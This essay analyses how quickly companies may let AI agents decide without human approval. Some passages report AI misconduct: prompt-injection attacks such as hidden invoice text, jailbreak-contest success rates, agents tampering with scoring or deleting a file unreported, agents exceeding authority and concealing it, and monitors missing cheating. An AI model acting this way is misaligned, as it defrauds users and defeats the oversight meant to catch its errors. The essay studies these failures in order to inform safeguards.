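People still have to check agents' work. An AI judge accepted 17.9% of the work by GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted every project the humans did, about two-thirds of the work it accepted did not meet their standard. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. The human evaluations may also be less reliable than their 94.4% agreement rate in 2025 suggests, because two people who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree about as often.

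The index is a poor guide to integration because each project comes with a complete brief and all the necessary files. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with clients or belonging to a team. They also left out back-end programming, because their evaluation website could not easily display it. An invoice agent, by contrast, has to find the right purchase order in a company's records and ask somebody when the order is missing. So the rise to 41.3% shows that agents can do far more of the work once people have prepared it, but it doesn't show that companies need less time to prepare it.

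Fast improvement can also give companies a reason to wait. Suppose today's agent would save a company $400,000 a year and cost $600,000 to set up. Next year's agent would save $800,000 a year and cost $400,000 to set up, because it needs less help. The table compares the company's choices over four years.

| Choice | Savings | Setup costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install now and keep the same agent | $1.6 million | $0.6 million | $1.0 million |
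| Wait a year, then install | $2.4 million | $0.4 million | $2.0 million |
| Install now and upgrade next year at no cost | $2.8 million | $0.6 million | $2.2 million |
| Install now and repeat the setup next year | $2.8 million | $1.0 million | $1.8 million |

Installing now is better than waiting only if the upgrade costs less than $200,000. Clean supplier records, access rights and a set of test invoices would still be useful with a new model, but the company would have to repeat its tests and would no longer need its workarounds for the old model's weaknesses. Waiting can also save money, since Anthropic charges 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for the version before it. But a company learns nothing about supervising agents while it waits.

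Improvements in models may slow adoption at first and speed it up later, once companies expect the next model to make less difference. Records of what companies spend when they change models would show which effect is stronger. If most of the original setup works with the new model, cautious companies have little reason to delay.

### Firms built around agents

A new insurer has no old claims system to connect and no staff whose habits have to change, so it can design its work for agents from the start. If such firms win customers, agents will handle a growing share of claims even if established insurers change nothing.

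The effect of new firms on overall adoption depends on their market share. Suppose agents decide 15% of claims at established insurers and 80% at new ones. If the new firms handle 2% of all claims, agents decide 16.3% of claims overall. If they handle 20%, the overall share is 28%. New firms could therefore be very efficient for years without raising the overall share much.

There is little evidence that new firms are taking market share in consequential functions, and what exists comes from other settings. Newer projects on GitHub are more likely than older ones to use coding agents, and younger American factories gained more from AI than older ones did. In McKinsey's survey, by contrast, the share of organizations scaling agents rose among large companies and stayed flat among smaller ones. But the survey sorts companies by revenue rather than age, so the results could hide a few fast-growing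 new firms among thousands of old small businesses.

Consulting is one industry where new competitors have appeared. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reports that AI companies are starting to do work they traditionally left to consultants. Established consultants have also benefited from demand for AI work. Intel Capital's *B(I)ack to the (AI) Future*, a post by a technology investor, says Accenture's bookings for generative AI work nearly doubled to $5.9 billion in its 2025 financial year.

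Banks and insurers are harder to displace, because a new firm needs licenses, capital and customers willing to trust it with their money. A forecaster can track displacement through the share of premiums, loans or payments handled by firms founded since 2023. Under the assumptions above, a 5% share by the end of 2028 would add about three percentage points to the share of claims that agents decide. If new firms hold less than 5%, a forecaster can safely focus on established companies.

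### What AI companies' revenue measures

AI developers have grown quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Customers don't spend that much on something they never use, so this is good evidence that use of AI has grown enormously.

Anthropic's revenue growth is weak evidence of how many companies have adopted AI. Its revenue grew twelvefold, but the share of US businesses using AI rose by about 42% over roughly the same period. Most of the revenue increase must have come from heavier use, individual subscribers, foreign customers or customers won from rivals.

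Revenue is an even worse measure of delegated decisions. Suppose a software company spends $1,000 a month on coding agents for each of its 50 programmers, and a person approves every change before release. The company pays $600,000 a year for agents that decide nothing alone. The invoice agent in an earlier example cost $48,000 a year for 100,000 invoices. If it released every payment without approval, the company using it would have delegated far more decisions than the software company, but the agent's developer would earn less than a tenth as much.

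Lower prices explain only a little of the slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52%.

Some customers have started to economize. EY (2026) surveyed at least 500 senior decision-makers in the United States and found that most were reconsidering their approach because of the cost of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI developers charge for. Technology Magazine's *While AI Scales, Capabilities Are Tested* (2026) cites a KPMG survey in which nearly half of business leaders had scaled back agents because the costs outweighed the benefits. In the McKinsey survey, only about 20% said operating costs had constrained their use of AI. The surveys asked different questions, and a company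 that dropped one agent out of ten could give KPMG the same answer as one that dropped them all.

Spending and delegation can move in opposite directions. A company might switch to a cheaper model, halve its bill and let the new agent decide more on its own. To measure delegation, developers or their customers would have to count the actions agents complete without anyone's approval.

### The drop-in remote worker

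Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a sufficiently capable agent would need very little integration. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that models could not yet learn a company's background as a new employee does, work on a problem for weeks instead of minutes, or use a computer as a person does. A model with all three abilities would be a "drop-in remote worker" that could join a company, message its colleagues and complete large projects.

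Aschenbrenner expected drop-in AI workers to be "dramatically easier to integrate" than weaker models, which would need "tons of schlep", or tedious work, before companies could profit from them. He thought it plausible that companies would still be fitting the weaker models into their workflows when drop-in workers arrived, in which case the economic benefits would come in a sudden jump. He considered drop-in workers likely by 2027, though he admitted that the error bars were large and that regulation or social choices could slow their use in medicine and law.

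Agents could plausibly spread faster than earlier systems because companies already know how to take on new people. A new accounts clerk gets a login, reads the procedures, sits beside a colleague and has a low payment limit for the first few months. The company doesn't have to rebuild its accounting system. An agent that could start the same way would avoid most of the work that slowed ERP.

Much of Aschenbrenner's technical forecast has held up. Agents now use computers well, and Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work for days on loosely defined engineering problems. It is harder to judge how well agents learn how a particular company works, which the Remote Labor Index doesn't measure. The best agent scores 41.3% on that index, so it still fails on most freelance projects, and the drop-in worker has not arrived.

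Adoption has been much slower than technical progress. In McKinsey's survey from May and June 2026, few organizations were scaling agents in any one function, and far fewer had cut jobs than had expected to. The results so far fit Aschenbrenner's argument as well as they fit the record of earlier systems. The survey took place before Fable 5.2 existed, and he had predicted slow integration for the models available then.

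Expert forecasts of full labor automation are weak evidence for any particular delay because they have shifted so much. The survey cited by Sarma and colleagues puts full automation 69 years after machines can outperform people at every task, which would make Aschenbrenner's quick integration look very unlikely. But the median date for full automation had moved 48 years, from 2164 to 2116, since the survey a year earlier.

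A better reason for doubt is that an agent added to an old process still needs the same approvals. Suppose a clerk prepares 20 invoices an hour for a manager who can approve 60. If an agent replaces the clerk and prepares 1,000 an hour, the manager can still approve only 60. To use the rest of the agent's capacity, the company has to change who approves what, which is the slow work the drop-in worker was supposed to avoid. The company also has to decide who is responsible for the agent's errors, and making the agent more capable doesn't settle that by itself.

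Aschenbrenner's claim about integration can be tested, even if his date turns out to be wrong, by measuring how long a general-purpose agent takes to go from contract to regular use at companies that hire no outside engineers. If it takes about as long as training a new employee, past ERP and RPA rollouts will be a poor guide to the next stage of agent adoption.

### Why AI companies send engineers to their customers

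For now, AI companies are hiring many more people to do integration. In May 2026 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which places "forward deployed engineers" inside customers' organizations to redesign their infrastructure and most important workflows. OpenAI controls the new company, which started with more than $4 billion from a group of investors and about 150 specialists from Tomoro, a consulting firm that OpenAI agreed to buy. According to Axios, the purchase of a second firm, Northslope, in July brought the number of engineers into the hundreds.

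Competitors have done the same. Intel Capital reports that Anthropic set up a services company with several investment firms to help mid-size businesses, and that Microsoft is spending $2.5 billion to place 6,000 engineers with customers.

The simplest explanation is that customers can't get enough value from agents without this help. AI companies also want the revenue from providing it. Intel Capital cites an estimate that partners of Amazon's cloud business earn $7.13 from services for every dollar Amazon earns from its own products. But that motive doesn't support the drop-in argument, because partners can earn that much only if customers need a lot of help. The amount raised for OpenAI's new company suggests that its backers expect this need to last several years.

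The engineers may still speed up adoption by supplying know-how, as consultants and service bureaus did in Attewell's account of business computing. An engineer who has connected agents to the same accounting software at ten companies should need less time at the eleventh.

The number of engineers available to set up agents for customers limits how fast agents can spread this way. The EU has about 44,000 companies with 250 or more staff. If Microsoft's 6,000 engineers worked in teams of five and each project took six months, they would complete 2,400 projects a year and need about 18 years to do one at every large EU company. If agents did enough of the programming for two engineers to finish a project in two months, the same workforce would complete 18,000 a year and need about two and a half years. Other suppliers would shorten both times, but each company would want agents in more than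 one function. A fall in the number of engineer-months per project would therefore be one of the best early signs that agents are about to spread faster than earlier systems, and AI companies could easily publish that number.

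## When is it worth letting an agent decide without approval?

Engineers can connect an agent to a company's payment system, but managers have to decide whether it may release money without approval. ERP and CRM systems rarely raised that question, because they stored and shared information while people made the decisions. A company that stops reviewing an agent's decisions has to accept errors it can't list in advance.

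### The cost of review and the cost of errors

A company can start by comparing what review costs with what it saves. Let h be the cost of having a person review one case, q the share of cases the agent gets wrong, d the share of those errors a reviewer would catch, and L the loss from an uncaught error. Reviewing a case prevents an average loss of q × d × L, so dropping review saves money when

h > q × d × L

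Suppose a clerk who costs $40 an hour takes six minutes to check an invoice, so the cost of a review, h, is $4. If the agent gets 2% of invoices wrong and the clerk would catch 80% of the errors, review costs more than it saves when the loss from an error, L, is below 4 / (0.02 × 0.8), or $250. For a $50,000 payment that the company would lose completely, the agent's error rate would have to fall below 4 / (0.8 × 50,000), or 1 in 10,000, before skipping review saved money.

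The loss from a mistaken payment often differs from the size of the payment. If the agent pays a regular supplier $50,000 twice, the supplier will probably return the second payment, and the mistake may take only an hour of staff time to fix. If the agent pays a fraudster who sent false bank details, the company may lose the whole payment.

Companies may have little reason to stop requiring approval for large payments, even if agents become accurate enough. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 test cases without a mistake. If it makes 500 payments of $50,000 a year, collecting those cases would take 60 years, and dropping review would save only $2,000 a year. If it also pays 80,000 small invoices a year, reviewing them costs $320,000, and it can test the agent on thousands of them within weeks. Agents could therefore decide on most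 of a company's invoices without approval but control only a small part of its spending.

Of the four numbers, d is the hardest to know. A company can measure it by mixing invoices with known errors in with the real ones and counting how many the clerks catch. Clerks probably catch a smaller share as agents improve, because they may stop looking closely when errors are rare. A clerk who checks 80 invoices a day sees one or two errors a day when the error rate is 2%, but only one every 125 working days when it is 1 in 10,000.

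When d is low, reviewers catch few errors, so review is less useful, but the agent is no safer. If reviewers caught nothing, a company following the rule would drop review however large the loss. It would then have to decide whether to use the agent at all by comparing the agent's total cost with that of the clerks who previously did the work, including the cost of errors in both cases.

Companies can also review only the cases the agent flags as uncertain. Suppose it flags 10% of invoices, and those contain three-quarters of its errors. The table compares the average cost per invoice when an uncaught error costs $500 and the other numbers stay the same.

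| What people review | Cost of review | Loss from uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every invoice | $4.00 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| No invoices | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Only flagged invoices | $0.40 | $4.00 | $4.40 |

Reviewing only flagged invoices is the cheapest option here, but it works only if the agent can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

### When the average misleads

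The rule uses averages, which can hide very different risks. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 invoices a year, with an average error rate of 2% and a loss of $100 per error. If the errors are independent, the agent will make about 2,000 a year, costing about $200,000. But the same average could come from a one-in-fifty chance each year that a faulty model update makes the agent get every invoice wrong, at a cost of $10 million. Following the rule would mean dropping review in both cases.

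Clerks make mistakes too, but they rarely all start making the same mistake at once, as copies of an AI model can. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a human reviewer if both copies misread an invoice in the same way. Having a clerk check a small random sample takes little work and protects against sudden, widespread failures. If the agent handles 400 invoices a day and gets every one wrong, a clerk who checks four of them will almost certainly notice on the first day. The same sample would take months to reveal an error that affects one invoice in a thousand.

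Attackers are another problem because they look for the cases in which an agent fails. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as white text on an invoice telling it to treat a new bank account as verified. An agent that makes one mistake in 10,000 honest invoices could fail on every invoice that contains the right hidden text. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, reported in March 2026 that 464 people had made more than 272,000 such attacks on 13 leading models, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

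Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests, reports that in a November 2026 contest to break models' safeguards, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% for the least. The contest did not measure payment fraud, but attackers of any kind can keep trying. At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Companies therefore need limits that work even when an attack fools the agent, such as a block on payments to bank accounts that have recently changed.

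Average loss is a poor guide when a single error could bankrupt a company. Suppose each unreviewed invoice carries a 1 in 100 million chance of a $100 million loss. The average loss is $1 per invoice, well below the $4 cost of review. Yet a company with 100,000 invoices a year would run a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of a loss that could bankrupt it, and no practical test could confirm that the risk was even that low. It would do better to cap the possible loss first, for example by having its bank refuse payments above a daily total, and only then compare the average loss with the cost of review.

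### Errors over many steps

The error rate in the rule is for a whole case, which may take an agent many steps. If a case takes 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of going right, and a single mistake spoils the result, the agent gets the case right about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). The table shows how quickly small error rates add up.

| Number of steps | 99% success per step | 99.9% success per step |
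|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

These figures assume that errors at different steps are independent. If the agent failed at every step on the same 1% of invoices, perhaps because they were illegible, it would complete the other 99% correctly regardless of the number of steps. Agents may also notice and repair their own mistakes, so a step-by-step calculation can overestimate how often they fail.

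Checks between steps make an agent much more likely to complete a task correctly. If a check after each step finds nine in ten errors and the agent corrects them, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the success rate over 20 steps rises from 82% to 98%. The best checks use information the agent did not produce, such as the total on the original purchase order. Asking the agent whether it is sure helps less, because whatever misled it may mislead it again.

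Making actions reversible reduces the loss from each error, but not the number of errors. Suppose a company holds each $50,000 payment for two days, and confirmation from suppliers during that time prevents 90% of the losses. L then falls to $5,000, and the error rate below which review costs more than it saves rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Software teams similarly limit losses by releasing a change to a few users first and keeping the old version ready. Hiring decisions are harder to reverse, because a good applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects may have taken another job by the time anyone notices.

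If the irreversible step comes last, a company can keep human approval for that step alone, as with the invoice agent in regular use, and still save most of the labor.

### How reliable are agents?

Standard tests measure the share of tasks that an agent completes, which is not enough to set q for a particular company. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on 70% of tasks and always fail on the rest, or it might have a 30% chance of failing each time it tries any task. In the first case, a company could give the agent only the tasks it always gets right, but in the second, it could not safely leave the agent alone with any task.

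Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Across all tasks, the first agent averages 1 and the second averages (2 × 0.7 − 1)², or 0.16.

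Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, using twelve measures. Besides consistency, they tested whether an agent copes when a tool fails or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", and how much harm it does when it breaks a rule. They also tested whether its stated confidence matches its results, which determines how well review of flagged cases can work.

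Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose sharply but reliability improved only slightly. Arvind Narayanan, one of the study's researchers, later put the reliability gain at five or ten percentage points in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine learning researchers. Companies have since released much more capable models, so the study's scores are out of date, but they show that reliability does not always improve as fast as accuracy.

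The overall reliability score is also stricter than some companies need. It penalizes an agent for reaching the same correct answer by different routes, which would matter more to an auditor than to a supplier waiting for payment. But it is more lenient in leaving out safety, which Rabanser and colleagues report separately so that a good average can't hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

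Gray Swan's tracker gives newer evidence on cheating, a failure in which an agent appears to finish a task without doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 settings and repeats each variant five times. Cheating can include tampering with the program that scores the agent's work or crossing a boundary the agent was supposed to respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

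In the results published in December 2026, agents cheated in between 0.8% of runs (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) and 62.8% (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash). Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the general state of the technology, and a forecast that treats agents as one group will hide that.

None of these percentages can be used as q. Gray Swan wrote its scenarios to measure cheating, and an ordinary invoice may offer less opportunity for it. The figures are also averages over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%, which would greatly understate the risk for a company whose work resembled that scenario.

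Cheating can also make review less effective. If an agent can't find a delivery record and enters a plausible one to get the invoice through, the clerk reviewing it won't see that the record was missing. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contains 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and tried to avoid detection or hide what it had done. The list shows that such behavior happens, but nobody can calculate its rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed over the same period.

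Automated monitors miss things too, so they are only a partial answer. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. A company that measures its agent's error rate with another AI model should also treat that rate as a lower bound.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

The loss from an error includes any compensation or fine, so it depends partly on the law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after he had traveled, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer, but British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

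The ruling is weak as a precedent, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot also gave only information and could not issue a refund. A company would still be taking a risk if it assumed that a court will treat its agent as somebody else's responsibility. The company may be able to recover some of the loss from the agent's supplier, but only if their contract allows it.

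Insurance could make rare, large losses easier to accept by turning them into a regular premium, but some insurers have moved to exclude losses caused by AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. These policies mainly cover harm to others, such as injury, property damage and defamation, so the exclusions matter more for an agent that deals with the public than for one that pays invoices. Where an exclusion applies, the company must bear the loss itself or buy separate cover.

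The law may require human oversight of some decisions even if it costs more than it saves. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, which include screening job applicants and assessing a person's creditworthiness, but not paying a supplier's invoice. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release from June, announced that Parliament had approved changes meant to make compliance easier. The duties now start on December 2, 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028.

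The delay did not change the EU AI Act's requirements for risk management, data governance and human oversight, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The oversight requirement means that people must be able to understand, monitor and stop a system, but they generally don't have to approve every case. A company could therefore comply and still let an agent decide alone. Other laws apply in the meantime, including EU data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect individuals.

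Companies also don't yet know exactly what compliance will involve. They could presume they comply if they followed the technical standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines to produce them in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. A cautious employer might therefore keep a person in charge of hiring decisions well into 2028, while a less cautious one could use the extra months to automate more.

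### Is adoption slowest where errors are costly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the best-known argument for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to be as important as electricity, but they expect it to take decades to change the economy. Inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use them and reorganizing work around them all take time, and progress at one stage doesn't remove the delays at the next.

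Narayanan and Kapoor predict that adoption will be slowest in "highly consequential tasks". Their main evidence is a collection of about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as assessing insurance risks or the danger of child abuse. Most of these still rely on simple techniques that are decades old. They attribute this largely to safety, because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation it will meet.

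One example is a tool from Epic, a medical software company, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during testing the model could use that doctor's diagnosis.

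Learning is also slower when errors do serious damage. AlphaZero, an AI program that taught itself chess, became better than any human within hours because it could lose any number of games without harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. Under the review rule, a company with a large L can't easily collect the experience that would lower q.

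The evidence from prediction tools is weaker than it looks. Those tools often use only a few facts about each person, in which case a complex model may predict little better than a simple one. Organizations may have kept the old techniques mainly because they worked well enough, and less for safety. Agents do work that simple statistics can't, so organizations have a stronger incentive to adopt them.

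Financial trading is an awkward case for the argument, because programs buy and sell shares without anyone approving each trade, even though a mistake can cost millions. Review is extremely expensive because the opportunity is gone by the time a person has looked at it, so h can exceed even a large expected loss. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, as an example of how regulators respond to new dangers. Regulators afterward added curbs such as automatic trading halts, but did not bring back human approval of each trade. Full automation can therefore continue despite costly errors if speed is valuable enough and somebody can limit the damage.

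Critics accept parts of the argument but doubt how much follows from it. *Lab vs. Life*, a mostly sympathetic analysis, suggests two replies that people who expect faster change could make. One resembles Aschenbrenner's argument that a capable enough agent will fit into existing work. The other is that less cautious companies could take business from those that wait, as Uber did from taxi firms when it disregarded taxi laws. *Lab vs. Life* concludes that the slow scenario depends partly on companies and governments choosing to resist the temptation to remove people from decisions.

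*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's impacts may well arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is sound, because slow and fast S-shaped curves would both start slowly, but it gives no reason to expect the later part to be fast. The journalist Derek Thompson finds Narayanan and Kapoor's framework useful for economic effects but isn't persuaded by their views on safety, according to their May 2026 reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

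In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor admit they were wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a bias. People once had years to get used to a technology while its price fell, but a new AI model reaches everyone at once. They think this has probably made adoption only slightly faster, because people don't necessarily use what they have access to. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day.

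The guide also argues that AI systems able to improve themselves would not overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan is a little more guarded. He says the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by self-improving AI, though he still expects organizations to take decades to adapt. The exception for a discontinuity makes his prediction safer but less informative, because people disagree most about whether one is coming.

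Narayanan's talk does make a more specific claim about agents. For now, he says, an agent can have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work, or operate without human approval. The review rule helps explain why. The more kinds of work an agent does, the harder it is to test on all of them, so its error rate stays uncertain. When L is large, that rate has to be tiny. A company could let an invoice agent work without approval by limiting it to known suppliers and small sums, which keeps its work narrow and the stakes low.

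The cost of errors is a good reason to expect agents to gain authority over small, reversible decisions first. In VentureBeat's survey, the companies that had dropped review did so only for low-risk agents or changes. The cost of errors gives much less reason to expect any particular delay. If the error rate in the invoice example fell from 2% to 0.2%, the loss below which review costs more than it saves would rise from $250 to $2,500, but the rule doesn't determine whether that would take one year or ten. Narayanan's claim would be wrong if several insurers let a general-purpose agent settle large claims without approval and kept doing so after its first expensive mistake.

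## What forecast follows when the evidence is combined?

Forecasting how many companies will let agents decide alone first requires a measure that someone could check. A suitable one is the share of companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue that, by the end of 2030, let an agent make final decisions in at least one consequential function without case-by-case approval.

A company counts if an agent in regular use releases small supplier payments by itself, even if staff approve the large ones and check a sample afterward. It doesn't count if the agent is still in a pilot, only proposes payments, or decides only trivial things such as the spelling on a website. A company needs such an agent in only one function to count, so a high share of companies counting would not mean that agents run large companies.

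The forecast has two factors:

share where an agent decides = share scaling agents × share of those that hand over decisions

A forecaster can take a starting value for the first factor from surveys and use earlier technologies to estimate how fast it might grow. The forecast therefore depends on which earlier technologies the forecaster chooses.

### Choosing the past cases

People who disagree about how quickly companies will adopt agents can each find a past case that supports their forecast. Someone who expects slow adoption can classify agents as business software and cite ERP, while someone who expects fast adoption can classify them as AI and cite chatbots. *The Outside View's Domain* satirizes this kind of reasoning in an imaginary dialogue. Plato argues that sleeping and waking each come from the other, so life and death must too. When Phaecrinon objects that these are different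 things, Plato replies that researchers have found the outside view more accurate, and that Phaecrinon is only looking for differences to avoid an obvious conclusion. But that research can't settle whether sleep and death belong in the same class.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people were using "outside view" for many different methods. Some extended a trend, some deferred to experts, and some distrusted anything that sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He worried that the good reputation of reference classes gives unearned credibility to other methods, such as doubling every estimate because things usually take longer than people expect. He asked forecasters to name their method, and to call a comparison an analogy if it rests on few cases or loose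 similarities.

By that standard, predicting the spread of agents from the adoption of ERP, RPA and cloud services is an analogy, and projecting AI's recent growth forward is trend extrapolation. Both can be useful, but the evidence that reference-class forecasting beats conventional estimates gives them little support, because it comes mostly from projects with many close precedents.

One safeguard is to use several cases instead of a single convenient one. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) tested this on private-equity investment decisions and found that a reference class did better than a few examples the decision maker already knew. Executives often use even fewer. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* reports that the head of a major film studio typically used one earlier film to forecast a new one's revenue, and said he had never used more than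 two.

*Bias Busters* also describes a private-equity group that used its plan to estimate the return on a current investment. The median estimate was about 50%, more than double the return on the most similar investments. The comparison gave the group reason to doubt its plan, but the investment was still under way, so nobody yet knew which figure was closer to the actual return.

In a second test, on film revenues, Lovallo and colleagues found that a method combining a reference class with attention to similarity beat regression models, which fit a formula to past data. The simplest way to take similarity into account is a weighted average:

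forecast = (s1 × x1 + s2 × x2 + …) / (s1 + s2 + …)

Here x is the outcome of each past case and s is its similarity to the new one. Suppose three earlier films earned $20 million, $40 million and $120 million, and the second is three times as similar to the new film as each of the others. The forecast is (20 + 3 × 40 + 120) / 5, or $52 million, compared with a plain average of $60 million.

Someone still has to judge similarity, which can reintroduce the original bias. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) reduces the role of judgment by finding, for each company, the group of similar companies that produces forecasts closest to actual sales. That requires many completed cases. A forecaster of agent adoption has only a handful of earlier technologies and no completed case of agents, so the best available protection is to state the weights and show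 how changing them affects the forecast.

### Which earlier technologies resemble agents?

The table compares four technologies with agents used in consequential functions. The first five rows are judgments about features likely to affect how fast agents spread. The growth rates come from the earlier adoption figures, which cover all EU firms for ERP and recent AI use, large EU firms for cloud services, and companies with more than ten robots for RPA.

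| Feature of agents | ERP | RPA | Cloud services | Recent AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need links to company records and new procedures | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| Carry out cases by themselves | No | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| Can start with one small process | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Handle cases nobody wrote rules for | No | No | No | Yes |
| Improve quickly during the rollout | No | No | No | Yes |
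| Features shared with agents | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Growth rate k | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Large companies scaling agents by the end of 2030, at that rate | 52% | 75% | 64% | 87% |

The last row starts from 40%, the share of respondents at large organizations who told Tinkoff and colleagues in mid-2026 that their organization was scaling agents. The log-odds of 40% are ln(0.4 / 0.6), or −0.405. At ERP's rate, they rise by 4.5 × 0.11 over the four and a half years to the end of 2030 and reach 0.090, which corresponds to 52%. At AI's recent rate, they reach 1.935, or 87%.

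Weighting each technology by its number of shared features gives (52 + 3 × 75 + 64 + 3 × 87) / 8, or about 75%. Counting every feature equally is arbitrary, and another forecaster could add or remove some, but the choice of weights makes little difference. Weighting all four technologies equally gives 70%.

The starting point and the shape of the curve are also uncertain. The 40% is a share of survey respondents, which may differ from the share of companies. The curves also assume that every large company will eventually scale agents. With a ceiling of 80%, ERP's rate would give 50% by the end of 2030 and AI's would give 73%. But agents themselves spread among large organizations with a k of about 0.7 in the past year. Without that ceiling, this rate would give 94%, though it rests on only two surveys.

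An S-curve also leaves out the possibility that a market shrinks. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models a market in which investment increases supply, supply uses up demand, and investment grows when supply is plentiful and demand is strong. If investment is too high, supply outruns demand, investment drops, and the cycle begins again. When several technologies are linked so that growth in one helps the others, the cycles can become irregular booms and busts. The model is theoretical, and the boom-and-bust patterns it reproduces are from sales of non-fungible tokens (digital certificates of ownership), which people often bought to resell. A company that depends on an agent to process its invoices won't drop it just because investors have lost interest, but a slump could still delay new projects and put some suppliers out of business.

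### How many companies would hand over decisions?

The second factor is much harder to estimate because no survey of large companies has measured it directly. Many companies that are scaling agents probably don't yet use them in consequential work, since agents are most often used in IT and knowledge management.

RPA provides a low proxy estimate. In Deloitte's 2020 survey, about 18% of the organizations that had started automating had more than 50 automations. This measures how often companies go from a first attempt to heavy use, not how often they let software act without approval. A company with five scripts that post transactions unchecked has given software more authority than one with 500 scripts whose every action needs staff approval. The 18% could be too low, because an agent needs to decide alone in only one function, or too high, because adding a script is easier than persuading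 auditors to remove an approval.

A higher stand-in comes from Plumb's report that 56% of companies with autonomous agents allow some unreviewed changes to live systems or are preparing to. Such changes can be consequential, but some would be too trivial to count. Companies that already have autonomous agents are probably more willing to delegate than the average company that is scaling agents.

Another VentureBeat report, *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), shows how much of the figure depends on plans. Of 157 organizations, 34% already let low-risk agents deploy changes without human involvement, and 33% were working to allow it within a year. In August, 32% already allowed it, so most of the month's decline was probably in plans. Companies could abandon more of those plans, since only 5% in the earlier report fully trusted their automated tests.

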